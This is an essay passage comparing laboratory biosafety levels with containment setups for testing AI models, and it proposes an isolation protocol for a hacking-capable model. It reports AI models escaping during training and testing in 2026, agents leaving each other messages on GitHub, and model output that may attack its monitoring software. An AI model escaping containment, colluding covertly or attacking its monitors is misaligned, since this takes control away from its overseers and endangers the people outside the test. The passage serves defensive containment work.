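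Guillotine would at best have partly addressed the incidents of 2026. Its channels stay open in normal use, so it provides well-guarded partial isolation and becomes an air gap only at the fourth level. Its designers planned for finished models, but the escapes happened during training and testing. Guillotine machines reject connections from one another to keep models from collaborating, but two agents could still leave each other messages on GitHub.

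### Biosafety levels for AI

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels, which require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in its original 2024 review used similar thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber level for abilities such as devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

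The comparison with biology works in some respects. Microbiologists assess the risk before they begin, as WHO's manual requires, and the NIST, NSA and CISA practices call for the same before a training run or test. Graded measures also save money, since a developer can keep its most expensive controls for the models that need them. The danger depends on the work as well as the artefact. *Coccidioides* needs BSL-3 as a mould but only BSL-2 in a patient's specimen, and a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with a command line and passwords.

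AI evaluators study transcripts after a test has ended, much as laboratory staff study a killed virus, and both assume that the material can no longer do anything. But according to the new practices, a model's output may contain attacks on the software that monitors it, so a transcript may still be active, as Dugway's supposedly inactivated anthrax was.

But Anthropic's levels and the biosafety levels have different main purposes. The third AI Safety Level, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, mainly makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for users to get help with weapons. Microbiologists would call protection against theft biosecurity rather than biosafety. A model that nobody can steal might still get out through a package store. Mickens and colleagues make a related point about the five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024, which also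 focus on theft.

Software is also very easy to copy, whereas a virus needs living cells and time to multiply. A laboratory can count its tubes of virus, but nobody can be sure of having deleted the last copy of a program that has escaped. Copying does help researchers repeat experiments. Anthropic could restart Claude many times from the same point in a transcript, while no biologist can rerun an infection from an identical start.

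Each new AI model may find an opening that the last one missed, whereas a BSL-4 building contains much the same viruses from year to year. AISI's judgement about open internet access went out of date in this way, so an AI containment level would need an expiry date, or at least a fresh assessment for every clearly more capable model.

The biggest gap is that AI has no agreed list of hazards. Microbiologists can use decades of infections to identify the most dangerous pathogens, but AI developers each write their own thresholds and largely decide for themselves whether a model has reached them. They also have to choose the containment before running the test that would tell them how dangerous the model is. Laboratories facing the same problem with close relatives of deadly viruses start at BSL-4 and move to lower levels later, and the same rule seems sensible for new models. AISI's separate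 ratings for the tools, the host computer and the network would describe a test better than a single number.

### Three artefacts, three choices

Suppose a laboratory has to study a tube of the coronavirus that caused SARS in 2003, an unknown program on a disk, and a new AI model with strong hacking skills.

Staff working with the SARS virus know how it spreads, so they can choose barriers that block those routes. BSL-3 is appropriate because people catch the virus through the air and the staff want to grow it. BSL-4 would cost more and exclude many trained people, but it would do little to prevent the mistakes that led to the infections in Singapore (a contaminated sample) and Beijing (probably a failed inactivation). The laboratory would do better to spend the money on testing every batch of killed virus and on sick pay for anyone who reports a fever. Staff can send their findings by ordinary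 e-mail, because scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in 2003.

Analysts can fully isolate an unknown program at little expense. They take a spare computer, remove its network and radio hardware, and read as much of the program's code as they can before running it. They write down their findings by hand. If the program does nothing, it may be waiting for instructions from a server, so they move it to a second machine behind a gateway that blocks all traffic. There they imitate the server's replies. They allow a real connection only if they understand it and can't learn enough without it. At the end they destroy both machines' disks.

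Testing the AI model takes more than one isolation setup, because the testers have several questions. They begin on air-gapped machines that hold the targets, the grader and a recent copy of the software packages. Each container has its own read-only copy of the packages, so agents can't exchange messages through a shared one. The testers confirm that every task has a solution, and they give the model a way to report that it is stuck. Transcripts leave through a one-way link to a separate computer, where staff treat them as possibly hostile.

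The testers then run the model behind the air gap in a simulated internet with invented companies, programmers and leaked passwords. If it attacks people outside its task there, the laboratory doesn't need a riskier test. If it doesn't, some questions may remain, such as whether it can find a real company's exposed passwords. The testers can study those through an allowlist and a monitored gateway, one run at a time, watched by someone who can end the run without asking a manager. Open internet access with the safeguards off is hard to justify for such a model after what happened at AISI.
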